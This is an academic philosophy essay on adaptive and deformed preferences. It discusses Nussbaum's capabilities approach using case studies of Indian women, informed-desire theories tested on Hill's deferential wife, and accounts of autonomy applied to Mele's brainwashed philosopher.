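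Nussbaum describes several Indian women whose attitudes to their circumstances changed. Vasanti stayed in an abusive marriage for years. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Nussbaum also talked with severely malnourished women in a desert village in Andhra Pradesh that had no reliable supply of clean water.

| | What they thought of it at first | What changed |
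|---|---|---|
| Vasanti | The abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot | She left, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police |
| Jayamma | Lower pay, and a husband who spent his earnings on himself, were just how things were | She has learned to demand things from the government and the health system |
| The women of Andhra Pradesh | They did not think of themselves as malnourished or of their conditions as unhealthy | After a government programme, they protested for clean water, electricity and a health visitor |

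Vasanti's change also depended on money. In a lecture, Nussbaum (2012) describes how Vasanti took out a loan through the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), an Indian organisation for working women, and used it to repay her brothers. She could then join SEWA's classes and learn to read and write.

None of these women is much like the fox, who had wanted the grapes and then stopped wanting them. The women of Andhra Pradesh had never had clean water and, as far as we know, had never particularly hoped for it. Vasanti kept wanting an end to the violence and more control over her livelihood, but she didn't yet see herself as having a right to either. Nussbaum therefore says a woman may need to take two steps. She has to see that her situation is bad, and she has to see that she is entitled to a better one. Vasanti had taken the first step before she left her husband, while Jayamma and the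 women of Andhra Pradesh had to take both.

Elster's tests work poorly in these cases. Under his formal condition, a change in the available options must not reverse a strict preference. To apply it, we need to know how the person ranked things before the options changed. A woman who grew up without clean water has only ever had one set of options. When the government programme arrives, she goes from having no view about clean water to wanting it. Elster's condition allows this, so it gives us no reason to question her earlier contentment.

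Reversibility doesn't help much either. The fox shows that he had adapted when he wants the grapes again, but these women had no earlier desire to recover. They now say they would not go back to living as they did, which suggests that their new preference came from learning. That counts in favour of the new preference, but it doesn't explain what was wrong with the old contentment, unless the only problem was that they lacked information.

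Elster also suggested that someone with many unsatisfied desires is probably not adjusting her desires to fit her options. Vasanti would pass this test, but it would not detect what Nussbaum thinks she lacked, the idea that her husband was violating her rights.

Elster's account also covers harmless changes, like that of the child who gave up wanting to fly. Nussbaum herself once hoped to be the best opera singer in the world, and plenty of children hope to be basketball stars until they stop growing. Elster was more interested in people under feudalism who did not aspire to political equality. Nussbaum argues that he can't distinguish those people from the children who gave up on basketball without saying what people have a right to, which includes equality but not a basketball career.

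Elster could reply that both changes reduce autonomy, and that the loss matters more in one case. But to explain why, he would probably have to mention the importance of what the person gave up, as Nussbaum does.

### Correcting preferences

Nussbaum argues that economists can't adequately correct preferences formed in deprivation without deciding what people ought to want. She starts with *subjective welfarism*, the view that social choices should count all existing preferences equally. A subjective welfarist has to conclude that Jayamma's wage should stay unequal because she has accepted it, and that the women of Andhra Pradesh didn't need clean water until they began to ask for it.

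Few economists accept this without some correction for ignorance. Christopher Bliss, who otherwise defends relying on people's own views of their lives, concedes that people in a poor country may not realize how unhealthy they are, while an expert will know. Correcting for ignorance resolves much of the Andhra Pradesh case. Once the women learn that dirty water is making them ill, their existing wish not to be ill gives them a reason to want clean water.

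Jayamma's case is harder, because she knew that the kiln paid women less. The economist John Harsanyi proposed a more demanding correction. He defined a person's *true preferences* as those she would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning, and "a state of mind most conducive to rational choice". Nussbaum asks which states of mind these are. Vasanti was frightened, and Jayamma had got used to thinking that husbands control the money. It seems reasonable to require that people choose without fear, without a hierarchy over them, and with a sense of their own worth, but these requirements already build much of the answer into the procedure. Harsanyi also excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from his calculation, even when they are among someone's true preferences. He argues that utilitarians care about others as members of one moral community, and that hostile preferences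 have no claim to be counted there. Nussbaum takes this as a sign that his deepest commitment is to equal respect for persons, and that satisfying preferences comes second.

Richard Brandt tried harder to keep values out of his procedure, which he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. A person reflects repeatedly on the available information, with no pressure from anyone's prestige, no rewards or punishments, and no evaluative language. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive or result from this process. Brandt thought the process would remove aversions that people have only because their culture taught them, such as aversions to collecting garbage and to marrying someone of another race, religion or nationality. An untaught child would feel neither, but Nussbaum observes that such a child might also have no aversion to cruelty, no concern for the poor and no passion for justice.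 If cognitive psychotherapy removed everything we learn from a culture, it would remove these attitudes too, so Brandt needs some way to decide which lessons to keep.

Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor in Ahmedabad, made videos for SEWA in which poor women did unfamiliar things such as health work. She said that the women who watched them gained the confidence to try. Other videos could teach women that they should never go out, or that they deserve to be beaten. Women might be glad to have watched either kind. Nussbaum thinks we regard only the first kind as correcting the viewers' preferences because we already believe that self-respect and economic independence are good.

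Someone who defines a person's good as what she would want if fully informed has a partial answer. Datania's videos showed viewers that women like them could do this work, which was true, while a film teaching them that they couldn't would have given them a false belief. But prejudice can make discouraging beliefs true. Nussbaum cites the economist Gary Becker, who argued that when employers and teachers expect little of a group, its members may invest less in their education and so become less productive. A girl in such a group might correctly predict that extra schooling would bring her little, and more information about her prospects would only confirm her decision to leave school. To criticize her situation, we have to compare her prospects with those she would have in a fairer society, and we have to say what would make it fairer.

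Nussbaum's conclusion seems right about Harsanyi and Brandt. A preference-based theory need not accept every case of contentment, though, because information alone would change what some of the women want. But a theorist who wants the procedure to produce free and equal citizens every time will have to build some commitment to freedom or equality into it.

### The list of capabilities

Nussbaum prefers to state the values openly. A *capability* is something that a person is really able to do or be. Her list of central capabilities has ten headings, and she argues that a decent government should guarantee all of them to every citizen, up to some threshold:

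- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation with other people
- a relationship with other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

This is a content constraint, and Nussbaum applies it without asking how a preference arose. In choosing a country's basic political principles, she counts a habitual preference to have something on the list but not a habitual preference to go without it. Two sisters might have learned opposite attitudes to voting from the same mother. Nussbaum would count only the preference of the sister who wants to vote, even though both preferences have the same history.

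Nussbaum thinks a lack of capabilities matters in itself. Here she follows Sen, who writes that people's inability to get the nourishment they need is important whether or not it makes them dissatisfied. He makes the same claim about people who cannot "lead a normal life" because of a handicap. This second claim is much more controversial, since many disabled people say their lives are good.

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum acknowledges that the list contains many functions that people over the ages have preferred not to grant to women. In the book she adds that some women still don't pursue them today. An obvious objection is that she is telling these women how to live, and Terlazzo (2014) makes a similar charge in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*. Perfectionists hold that some ways of living are better than others regardless of what people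 want, and liberals generally try to keep such judgements out of politics.

Nussbaum defends her view by arguing that the government should guarantee the capability and leave the person free not to use it. A citizen with enough food may fast, and a woman with the right to go unveiled may veil. Nussbaum's example is Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil. When a political lobby asked her to help make veiling compulsory for all Pakistani women, she vehemently opposed the idea. She wanted to live traditionally herself, but she didn't want other women to lose the choice.

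This makes the constraint weaker than it first looked. It doesn't imply that Hamida Khala's preference for veiling is a mistake, but it gives no weight to a preference that women should not have the choice. Nussbaum can therefore avoid dictating how people live, although she still has to say which opportunities matter most, and someone who values obedience above choice will not accept her answer.

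### What informed desire adds

Nussbaum's list is meant to depend partly on what people want. She rejects "platonism", her name for the view that people's desires have no part in justifying claims about what is good. She thinks it disdainful to ignore that the women of Andhra Pradesh are happy with their new conditions and would not go back.

Nussbaum gives *informed* desire two roles. It is evidence about what belongs on the list, and it adds some support for the list once the main argument is in place. The evidence comes from people who know the alternatives and can speak without intimidation. Nussbaum once gave property rights little prominence, partly because she associated them with American libertarians who opposed redistribution. Women in India told her how much it mattered to them to inherit equally and hold land in their own names, and she concluded that her thinking had been muddled.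 She now gives property a much more prominent place on the list.

The evidence can also count against an item. Nussbaum added the relationship with animals and nature because Scandinavian participants in her project insisted that no life could be truly human without it. Some participants from South Asia disliked animals and thought the item frivolous when people were suffering. She also suspects that people can get used to living with or without nature, just as Elster's farm labourer could get used to the city or the countryside. She keeps the item on the list but is less confident about it.

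She is more confident about literacy, health and freedom from violence because people's preferences for these seem to change in only one direction. Women who learn to read enjoy it and don't wish to unlearn it. She says that none of the women's stories she tells could plausibly be told in reverse. She therefore gives later endorsement some weight after all, both as a sign that a society which guarantees these capabilities will be stable and because she thinks that respecting people includes respecting what they reach out for.

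Nussbaum acknowledges that if desires are so easy to shape, any regime could defend itself by pointing to the desires it has produced. She replies that human personality has some structure that culture doesn't create, and quotes the ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus, who wrote that no argument can convince a hungry person that he isn't hungry. This is persuasive about food and clean water, but less so about political rights or owning land, which people have often gone without for generations. People may also refuse to reverse a change that has taught them nothing, as Elster noticed in the case of addiction.

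The agreement she looks for is also not fully independent of her list. She trusts people's judgements when they are secure from desperate want, able to learn about the world, and free from hierarchy and fear, and she acknowledges that these conditions are closely related to the central capabilities. This seems a sensible way to find reliable judgements, but someone who doubts the value of equality will also doubt a procedure that begins by making everyone equal.

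Nussbaum's examples so far are of people who gained from the change. At the end of her chapter, she considers what men are willing to grant women and retells Rabindranath Tagore's 1913 story "Haimanti". A young man loves his educated wife and sees that his parents' cruelty is destroying her health. He could take her away, but his father shouts at him and he doesn't, and she dies. He fully understands what he did wrong, yet he describes centuries of family duty as running in his blood. Nussbaum doubts that better conditions would reveal a freer man underneath his habits. If she is right about him, we can't expect informed desire always to agree with the list, and his wife's claim to leave can't depend on his coming to accept it.

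### Bargains and second-best choices

Some philosophers think Nussbaum has misdescribed the women. Harriet Baber argues that they never preferred the conditions they lived in, and would have chosen something better if it had been available and they had known about it. Jayamma took the kiln's wage because the alternative was no wage. From this we can infer that she preferred low pay to none, but not how she ranked low pay against equal pay. She resembles Enoch's would-be composer, who takes up philosophy without ever thinking it better than composing.

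On this view, a preference-based theory can easily explain why the women are badly off. They don't have what they would most like to have. Baber adds that when people in poor circumstances do acquire a taste for something we regard as bad, they are usually better off if they get it.

Several points in Nussbaum's own chapter support Baber. Vasanti always hated being beaten, and Nussbaum wonders whether "preference" is the right word for putting up with abuse. She also reports that women learn to want property rights and clean water within a few weeks. If deprivation had deformed their desires, we might expect the change to take longer. And she cites research on everyday resistance in South Asia, which found that what women say in front of their oppressors can be very different from what they tell people they trust.

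But some women seem to misjudge their own position. Sen discusses the sociologist Maria Mies's study of women in Narsapur who made lace at home for the world market. Mies found that the women shared the common view that lacemaking was a spare-time activity and not real work, and so could not bargain for a fair wage. They would presumably have accepted more money if a buyer had offered it. Baber is right that they didn't prefer to be poor, but they didn't think they had grounds to ask for more.

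Nussbaum can answer Baber by separating general preferences from specific ones, as she does in a note on Becker, where she says that a woman's wish for a flourishing life may be intact while false beliefs distort her view of how much education she needs. She can also repeat her point that knowing what one would like is different from knowing what one has a right to. Jayamma's own ranking of wages is probably enough to judge what would make her better off, but it isn't enough to judge whether the kiln wronged her, because people would like many things that nobody owes them.

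Uma Narayan makes a related objection to the way Western feminists often describe women elsewhere. She discusses women of the Pirzada community in Old Delhi, who live in seclusion and veil in public. These women know that the customs restrict them, but they value the respectability the customs bring and would suffer for defying them. Narayan thinks they are bargaining with a patriarchal society, and that it is a mistake to see them either as dupes who accept everything they are taught or as prisoners who have no choice. Their options come in bundles, so a woman may accept the veil because she wants other things that come with it.

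We therefore can't infer from a woman's acceptance of a bundle that she likes each part of it, or that her judgement is faulty. A government that simply forbids the veil takes away her best available bargain and may leave her confined to the house. Nussbaum can largely agree, since she proposes to guarantee women more options and let them choose. The disagreement is mostly about how to describe women who don't yet have those options.

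Serene Khader tries to keep the content constraint without treating the women as damaged. She defines troubling preferences as those that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that the person would probably give up under better conditions. Her definition doesn't require any failure of autonomy. A woman who eats last may be able to run a business or outmanoeuvre her mother-in-law, and may eat last partly to keep the peace with her. Khader wants development workers to learn such things by deliberating with the woman before deciding that she needs to change.

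Khader's definition still refers to where a preference came from. Dale Dorsey denies that a preference's origin could be what is wrong with it. He takes no position on whether the standard examples of adaptive preferences are objectionable, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. Nussbaum's rule for the list seems to support him. She discounts a habitual preference for illiteracy but counts an equally habitual preference for reading, so habit can't explain the difference. Her example of the opera singer seems to support him too, since the singer adapted and nothing went wrong.

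Dorsey's argument is strong against objections to adaptation itself, but a preference's history can still be evidence. We often don't know whether a person's situation is bad, and we ask her because she usually knows best. Her answer is less informative if she would have given it however bad things were. A doctor who knew how the widows near Singur had been living would have had good reason to examine them, whatever they said about their health.

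## The deferential wife with full information

Baber's defence of Jayamma depends on what Jayamma would do if she were offered something better. Some people might turn the better offer down. In *Servility and self-respect* (1973), the philosopher Thomas Hill describes a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and moves to a new city for his career. She has few interests of her own and considers them less important than his. She is happy, but she doesn't serve him in order to be happy. She readily agrees that women are men's equals in mind and body, but she believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family, and she is proud of doing it well.

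Hill found the case puzzling because servility seems to be a vice, but if the wife sacrifices only her own interests, it is hard to see what right anyone has to complain. He concluded that she lacks self-respect. He later wrote in *Self-respect reconsidered* that a servile person may be unaware of her status as an equal, or may value it less than she should.

In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Michael Garnett isolates the problem by also assuming that nobody threatens the wife, divorce would not ruin her, and she isn't making the best of bad options. He grants that this is unrealistic, since most women who accept unequal relationships probably do so because their alternatives are worse. He compares them to someone who hands her purse to a mugger. Her options are the problem, and there may be nothing wrong with her values. The wife in Hill's example would defer to her husband even if she had good alternatives,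 so any fault must lie in her values or in how she acquired them. A full-information theorist has to ask whether she would still have those values if she knew all the relevant facts.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Nussbaum worried that Richard Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy would remove too many desires, but it may remove too few of the deferential wife's. Brandt defines it as the process of "confronting desires with relevant information, by repeatedly representing it", in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. Information is relevant if having it in mind would affect what the person wants. Brandt counts any desire that would survive this process as rational, whatever the desire is for.

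The process is supposed to undo faulty conditioning. According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, it modifies associations that people formed in childhood, either from coincidences or by generalizing from one thing to similar things. A girl whose father shouted at her for interrupting may grow up afraid to disagree with any man. If she repeatedly pictures men who would welcome her opinion, the fear should fade.

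Suppose that Hill's wife has the five desires below.

| What she wants | Why she wants it | What she pictures in therapy | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| To move to the new city | She thinks her husband's new job will bring him home earlier | The job's real hours, which are longer | The desire goes |
| To leave all the money to him | She assumes that he will always provide for her | How widows and divorced women have managed | The desire weakens |
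| To keep quiet among his friends | Her father used to shout at her | His friends' interest in what she thinks | The desire goes |
| To spend time with him | She loves him | What he is really like | The desire survives, if he is good company |
| To put his wishes before hers | She thinks this is a wife's role | How she learned this, and how other couples live | The desire probably survives |

Brandt would have some reason to expect the last desire to go as well. He was suspicious of desires that people pick up from the praise and example of others and could not have acquired from experience of the thing itself. But the wife has plenty of experience of serving her husband. When she does, he is pleased and she feels proud, so picturing it vividly may strengthen the desire. She will also learn that her parents taught her to defer, but this need not weaken the desire, just as learning that they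 taught her to keep her promises need not make her less honest.

The therapist can't tell her that she has the same moral rights as her husband, or that she ought to care about them, because Brandt allows no evaluative language. The therapist can tell her what the law says, but that may not help if she is unaware of her moral status or values it too little.

Brandt also accepts that some desires may become so fixed early in life that no amount of vivid reflection would remove them. He counts these desires as rational because facts and logic have influenced them as much as they can. Suppose that two sisters learn to defer to men from the same parents, one at the age of four and the other at fourteen. If the therapy works only on the sister who learned later, Brandt has to say that her desire to defer is irrational and her sister's is rational, which means that teaching deference earlier can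 help it pass his test.

*Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that Brandt's method distinguishes psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones but doesn't show which desires are rational. The sisters' case casts doubt even on whether it can identify healthy desires, since a desire may resist treatment because the damage was so thorough.

### Railton's adviser

Peter Railton defines a person's good as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and made no errors of thought or instrumental reasoning. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) discusses Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. A fully informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would do him more good, so he would want his actual self to want those.

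Railton asks what a person's informed self would want for their actual self because information can change tastes. A labourer who had learned all of mathematics might want to prove a difficult theorem. He would have no reason to recommend this to his actual self, who has never studied mathematics and couldn't follow the proof.

The wife's adviser is the wife herself with all the facts. She would probably recommend keeping some savings. Whether she would recommend less deference depends on how much weight she gives her own interests, and knowing more about her options need not change that weight. Suppose the wife gives her own gains and losses a quarter of the weight she gives her husband's. She believes moving to the new city would benefit him by 10 units and harm her by 8, so she favours it by 10 − ¼ × 8 = 8 units.

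With full information, she learns that the job is worth only 6 to him and that losing her friends would be a loss of 16 to her. She still favours the move, because she gives her own loss a quarter of the weight she gives his gain, and 6 − ¼ × 16 = 2. If she gave herself equal weight, she would oppose it by 10. If the job had been worth only 3 to him, learning the facts would have changed her mind and she would have wanted to stay, but she would have been just as deferential.

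Garnett's account of deference helps explain this. A deferential person treats someone else's desires as weighty reasons for action, whatever those desires are for. The wife wants to move because her husband wants to, and if he wanted to stay, she would want to stay too. Her deference therefore doesn't rest on any belief about the city that new information could correct.

Railton's definition also allows the adviser to approve of a desire for the wrong sort of reason. Suppose the informed wife no longer sees any value in deferring. She might still want her actual self to go on wanting to serve, because her actual self is content, it is late to start a new career, and resenting her marriage would make her miserable. These would be state-given reasons, like the fox's reason for losing his taste for grapes. They bear on whether the wife should try to change now, but they are not reasons to raise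 a daughter to be like her.

Railton also thinks people can discover their interests by trial and error. Lonnie might happen to drink some clear liquids, feel better, and come to want them when he is ill. The wife might discover that she enjoys an evening class. But she is unlikely to try one unless her husband wants her to, so her deference limits the experience that might correct it.

### Desires that survive the facts

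Superson (2005), in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests*, argues that tests like Brandt's fail to exclude what she calls deformed desires, such as women's slavish desires, because a woman can have them while fully informed and free of psychosis. Requiring her desires to be coherent does not help either, since a fully informed and coherent set of desires may still be deformed, as a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Superson's later book, *The Moral Skeptic*, explains.

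In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Feminist Moral Psychology* (2009), Superson writes that deformed desires form in response to unjust social conditions, that satisfying them mainly benefits an unjust social order, and that they typically involve deception about what the person wants or what is good for her. A defender of full information can reply that information removes deception. If the wife serves her husband because she has heard that independent women are always miserable, learning the truth might well change her mind.

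This reply probably applies to many real women. But Hill's wife need not be wrong about anything Brandt or Railton would count as a fact. She could learn that her upbringing was unequal and that men benefit from wives like her, and say she is glad her husband benefits.

Susan Babbitt's explanation is that oppression can diminish a person's interest in her own flourishing. Information will not correct this if she lacks a sense of self that would support a full idea of flourishing. The wife might learn that she has the talent to run a business, and find this about as important as learning that she could become a good juggler. Babbitt still sees some merit in defining autonomous choice by full information and good reasoning, since this respects individuals without implying that whatever they choose is good.

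Babbitt thinks that such a person may need experiences that change who she is before she can appreciate what she has been missing. This seems plausible, but people who took the devotion drug would also report that they had been missing something. To tell the two kinds of change apart, Babbitt relies on the claim that people have an objective interest in flourishing, whether or not they care about it. This claim is a content constraint, like Nussbaum's list of capabilities.

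### Could anyone be fully informed?

In the mid-1990s David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether anybody could be fully informed in the way these theories require. One of Sobel's examples is the first kiss. To know what each possible first kiss would be like, a person would have to experience them all, but after one she could no longer experience the others as somebody who had never kissed anyone.

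The wife's adviser has the same difficulty with whole lives. Part of what it is like to be Hill's deferential wife may be never having seriously imagined living otherwise. Anyone who also knows what an independent life is like can no longer have that experience. Perhaps the adviser could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. Sobel doubted that this would let her compare the lives reliably.

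Rosati worries that the same information affects different people differently, because what they notice and care about depends on their character. To appreciate independence fully, the wife may need confidence she lacks. If we give it to her, she may no longer appreciate devotion as she did. Whoever chooses the adviser's traits therefore partly decides what she recommends. The actual wife could also reasonably ask why she should take advice from a woman with such a different character, much as Carlsmith wondered why he should defer to a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain.

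Zhuang presses a similar point against Railton. In Zhuang's example, David feels nothing for music, but with full information he would become a fan and want his actual self to go to a nearby festival. Zhuang finds it counterintuitive that going would be good for David if he wouldn't enjoy it. Railton could answer that the informed David would know that his actual self wouldn't enjoy the festival, and so wouldn't recommend going.

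Sobel still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being available. His doubts matter less when the question is whether a new job has long hours, since the wife can find that out without living another life. They are much more serious when she has to compare a life of deference with one she has never led.

### The requirement of equal worth

Superson proposes adding a condition inspired by Kant to the informed-desire tests. She argues that deformed desires are irrational for an agent who appreciates her own equal worth. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her later book counts a desire as irrational whenever satisfying it would be inconsistent with the agent's objective value. The wife would then have to count her losses as fully as her husband's gains, and would refuse to move. Superson's condition therefore addresses the fault Hill found in the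 wife, whereas more facts about cities and jobs would not.

It is less clear what else the condition excludes. The wife could say that she fully appreciates her equal worth and that an equal is free to devote her life to somebody, as nuns and nurses do. Andrea Westlund distinguishes her from an extreme anti-feminist who also defers to her husband but takes criticism seriously and gives her reasons, such as her reading of the Bible. Westlund considers the anti-feminist autonomous, but not Hill's deferential wife. To call both women's desires irrational, Superson would need to explain what is wrong with the anti-feminist's view of her own worth, other than that it leads her to defer.

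It may also be hard to tell which real women the condition applies to. Sperry (2013), in *Dupes of Patriarchy*, criticizes Superson on similar grounds, describing six ways a woman's choice can be related to deformed desires.

A deeper problem is explaining where the condition gets its authority. Perhaps it comes from the wife's own values, because deep down she already believes that she matters as much as anybody else. This would suit a subjectivist, but her upbringing may have destroyed that belief along with her ambitions. Garnett calls a similar difficulty for theories of autonomy the problem of the plastic self. Human psychology is so malleable that deference can be as firmly part of a person's deepest self as any other value.

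A Kantian might answer that every rational agent is committed to valuing herself, whatever her parents taught her. If so, the condition would come from the wife and nobody could have trained it out of her. But the Kantian would have to show that people who don't value themselves are making a mistake in reasoning, and Stark (1997) criticizes Kant's treatment of the question in *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself*.

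Alternatively, we can say that the wife has equal worth whatever she or any improved version of her thinks. We can then criticize her deference directly, because it is inconsistent with her worth. But this criticism relies on a condition imposed from outside, so we no longer need to imagine her with full information.

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, makes a more general complaint of this kind. As Sobel reports it, Enoch thinks subjectivists naturally start from people's actual desires because they want a person's good to engage her as she is. They then notice that judging her good by her actual desires often gives the wrong verdict, so they idealize the desires to repair the theory. Enoch is willing to grant that the repaired theory gives the right verdicts, but argues that many different theories could do that, so subjectivists still need an independent reason for the repair.

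Sobel answered that information makes people's desires respond to the options as they really are. He added that anyone trying to rig the result would be unlikely to choose full information, since we know so little about what a fully informed person would want. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Even if Sobel is right about information, his answer doesn't justify Superson's condition. The wife may already know exactly what life in the new city would be like. The condition changes how much her own losses count, and Superson adds it because the tests give the wrong result without it. Sobel says that an idealization loses its rationale to the extent that it can't be expected to give a more accurate forecast of the options.

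Sobel also argues that something can suit a person who doesn't yet want it. A man who has never tried butter pecan ice cream might love it. If the wife would love independence once she knew what it was like, her informed desires already give the right answer without Superson's condition. The condition matters only if she would remain unmoved. But in that case it may produce what Railton wanted to avoid, an account of a person's good that she would find "intolerably alienating". Superson could reply that the wife who remains unmoved is the one whose upbringing did the most damage, so a theory that leaves her out fails in the case where it is most needed.

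### Counting the desires she has

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends a theory that doesn't idealize at all. A person's life goes better when she gets something she wants for its own sake, and still wants at the time, and worse when such a desire is frustrated. Each gain or loss is proportional to the strength of the desire, and her welfare is the sum of them. The theory avoids Enoch's question about why we should idealize, but it seems to imply that Hill's wife is doing very well.

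Heathwood replies that satisfying a desire can be good in itself and bad overall. A thirsty man who drinks from a polluted river benefits at first, but then he falls ill and loses more than he gained. The wife's deference could be bad for her in the same way. If pleasing her husband gives her 10 units of satisfaction a year, and friendships and work of her own would have given her 15, her desire to serve leaves her worse off, even though each satisfaction adds something to her life.

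But the figures could be the other way round. She might be the sort of person who is happiest serving someone, and Heathwood would then have to accept that deferring is good for her. He denies that an objectionable origin, even brainwashing, is enough to make a desire defective. He can make sense of an "inauthentic" desire only as one that conflicts with many of the person's other desires. The wife's desire to serve conflicts with very few, since she has hardly formed any others.

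Heathwood explains our unease by saying that we judge lives by their dignity, virtue and achievement as well as their welfare, and that a life can be good by one standard and bad by another. He could therefore say that the wife's life goes well for her and still not wish it on anyone.

This position is consistent, and it doesn't require supposing that the happy wife is unhappy underneath. But a judgement about dignity that doesn't depend on what she wants is itself an independent constraint, applied to something other than her welfare. Heathwood also can't say that her parents harmed her if she is as happy as she would otherwise have been, though many people will think they did. He believes the simple theory is probably false anyway, for the unrelated reason that it implies people can benefit from events they want to happen but never hear about.

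Garnett also takes the wife's approval at face value. He argues that she can choose a deferential marriage fully autonomously and still have a less autonomous life, because her husband's wishes settle so much of what she does. She therefore misses part of the good of writing her own life. This criticism can apply even if she is informed and rational and her desires are her own. If she replies that she has never cared about writing her own life, Garnett would have to persuade her that it is good for her anyway.

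## The brainwashed convert

Hill's deferential wife learned her values over her childhood, but in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, the philosopher Alfred Mele describes a woman who acquires hers overnight. Ann and Beth teach philosophy in the same department. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. She made herself this way over years of thinking about what she wanted from life. Beth is just as talented, but after equally careful thought she decided that several other things matter more to her than philosophy. Their dean wants more publications, so he pays psychologists to find out what drives Ann, then pays brainwashers to give Beth the same values without her knowledge and remove any competing ones. Beth wakes up as tireless as Ann, and when she reflects on her new way of life, she thoroughly approves of it.

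Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous in her devotion to philosophy and that Beth is not. If he is right, the difference must lie in how they came to be devoted, because they now want the same things and feel the same way about wanting them.

### Wanting to want it

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account of free will gives no way to tell the two women apart. It builds on the idea that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants to be moved by his desire to abstain, while a willing addict has the same craving and is happy to act on it. On this hierarchical account, a desire is a person's own if they want to be moved by it, so the craving is the willing addict's own but not the unwilling addict's. Cyr explains that philosophers call such accounts *structuralist* because they depend only on how a person's mind is organized at the time of action.

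Beth's desire to work all day counts as her own on Frankfurt's account because the brainwashers also gave her the desire to be moved by it. If they had interfered less and given her only the first desire, she would have woken with a compulsion to write papers and a wish to be rid of it, and Frankfurt could have called the compulsion alien to her.

Adding a third level of desire would not help, since the brainwashers could install that too, and Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, makes this point about every level. Frankfurt later proposed that no further level is needed once a person is satisfied with a desire and has no interest in changing it, but Beth is perfectly satisfied with hers. According to Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, Gerald Dworkin also required that no influence make the person's endorsement alien to them. Beth's endorsement seems to fail this requirement,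 but we still need to know which influences have that effect.

The philosopher Joshua Knobe doubts that endorsement explains our reactions to such cases at all. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (2024), he imagines Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people think the craving isn't part of her true self. But if Sandra is instead averse to heroin and wishes she weren't, so that she could fit in with her friends, people tend to think the aversion is part of her true self, even though she rejects it. Knobe concludes that whether people see a desire as part of someone's true self depends on how good they think the desire is.

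Someone who feels that a sect member "isn't really himself" may therefore just have a low opinion of the sect. This is a good reason to start from Ann and Beth, because our opinion of working twelve hours a day applies equally to both.

### Would she have resisted?

John Christman proposed in 1991 that we should look at how a desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out his three conditions. In outline, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

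1. they did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention;
2. their lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
3. their reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Beth fails the first condition because she would have tried to stop the brainwashers if she had known what they were doing. Ann passes, since she watched her own devotion grow and encouraged it. Christman doesn't require anyone to have chosen their values from nothing, which would be impossible.

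In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, his reply to Mele, Christman (1993) admits that irrelevant accidents could affect what a person would have done in the imagined situation. He also notes that people can feel differently about a desire and about how they got it. Someone might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of their "crotchety old teacher". They would probably have resisted those methods, so they seem to fail the test, yet their love of playing seems as much their own as Amy's love of tennis is hers.

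It also matters whose resistance we ask about. If we showed the new Beth a film of the brainwashing, she might say she was lucky it happened. Christman therefore has to ask whether the old Beth would have resisted, which means relying on prior endorsement. This works because the old Beth was an adult with settled values of her own.

A child has no such values to consult. Suppose Tom grows up in the sect that Mara's drug would have made her join. His parents teach him at three to love the founder, at seven to treat doubt as a kind of pride, and at twelve to check every new idea against the founder's writings. Nobody drugs or hits him. At twenty he thinks calmly about his upbringing, finds nothing inconsistent in it, and is grateful. He would not have resisted any stage of it, because he judged each new lesson by the ones before.

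Christman might say that teaching a child to distrust doubt inhibits self-reflection. But Tom reflects a great deal, and only his standards are unusual. To discount his reflection, we would have to show that those standards are not his own. Christman says in his reply that his test should cover values and character traits as well as desires, so we can try applying it to the standards:

1. Tom's devotion at twelve is his own if he would not have resisted its development, judging by the standards he had at seven.
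2. This shows little unless the standards he had at seven were also his own.
3. Those were his own if he would not have resisted *their* development, judging by the standards he had at three.
4. We then have to ask about the standards he had at three, and so on.

This regress ends, since Tom was once a baby with no standards, but it ends in values he never endorsed. If Christman accepts those values as a starting point, Tom passes, but if he rejects them, nobody does, because Ann also began with whatever her parents taught her. Christman could require that a child's early standards leave room for doubt, but this would be an independent constraint, and Tom's approval would no longer decide whether he passes. Enoch takes alienation, in Christman's sense, to be a feeling, but testing for that feeling wouldn't help either, because Tom feels entirely at home with his values.

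### Bypassing the person

Mele's own account in *Autonomous Agents* doesn't rely on anyone's approval. Adults have some control over their mental lives, since they can compare a new value with their old ones, look for evidence against it, and encourage or discourage it. Roughly, Mele holds that a person isn't autonomous with respect to a value if they acquired it in a way that bypassed these capacities, didn't arrange this themselves, and now can't in practice get rid of it. He makes an exception if the person has other values that support the new one and didn't come from the same treatment. Beth has no such values, because the brainwashers removed the values that competed with philosophy and supplied any that now support it.

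| | Frankfurt | Christman | Mele |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Her own | Her own | Her own |
| Beth | Her own | Not her own | Not her own |
| Beth, if she had hired the brainwashers | Her own | Probably her own | Could be her own |
| Tom | His own | Probably his own | Unclear |

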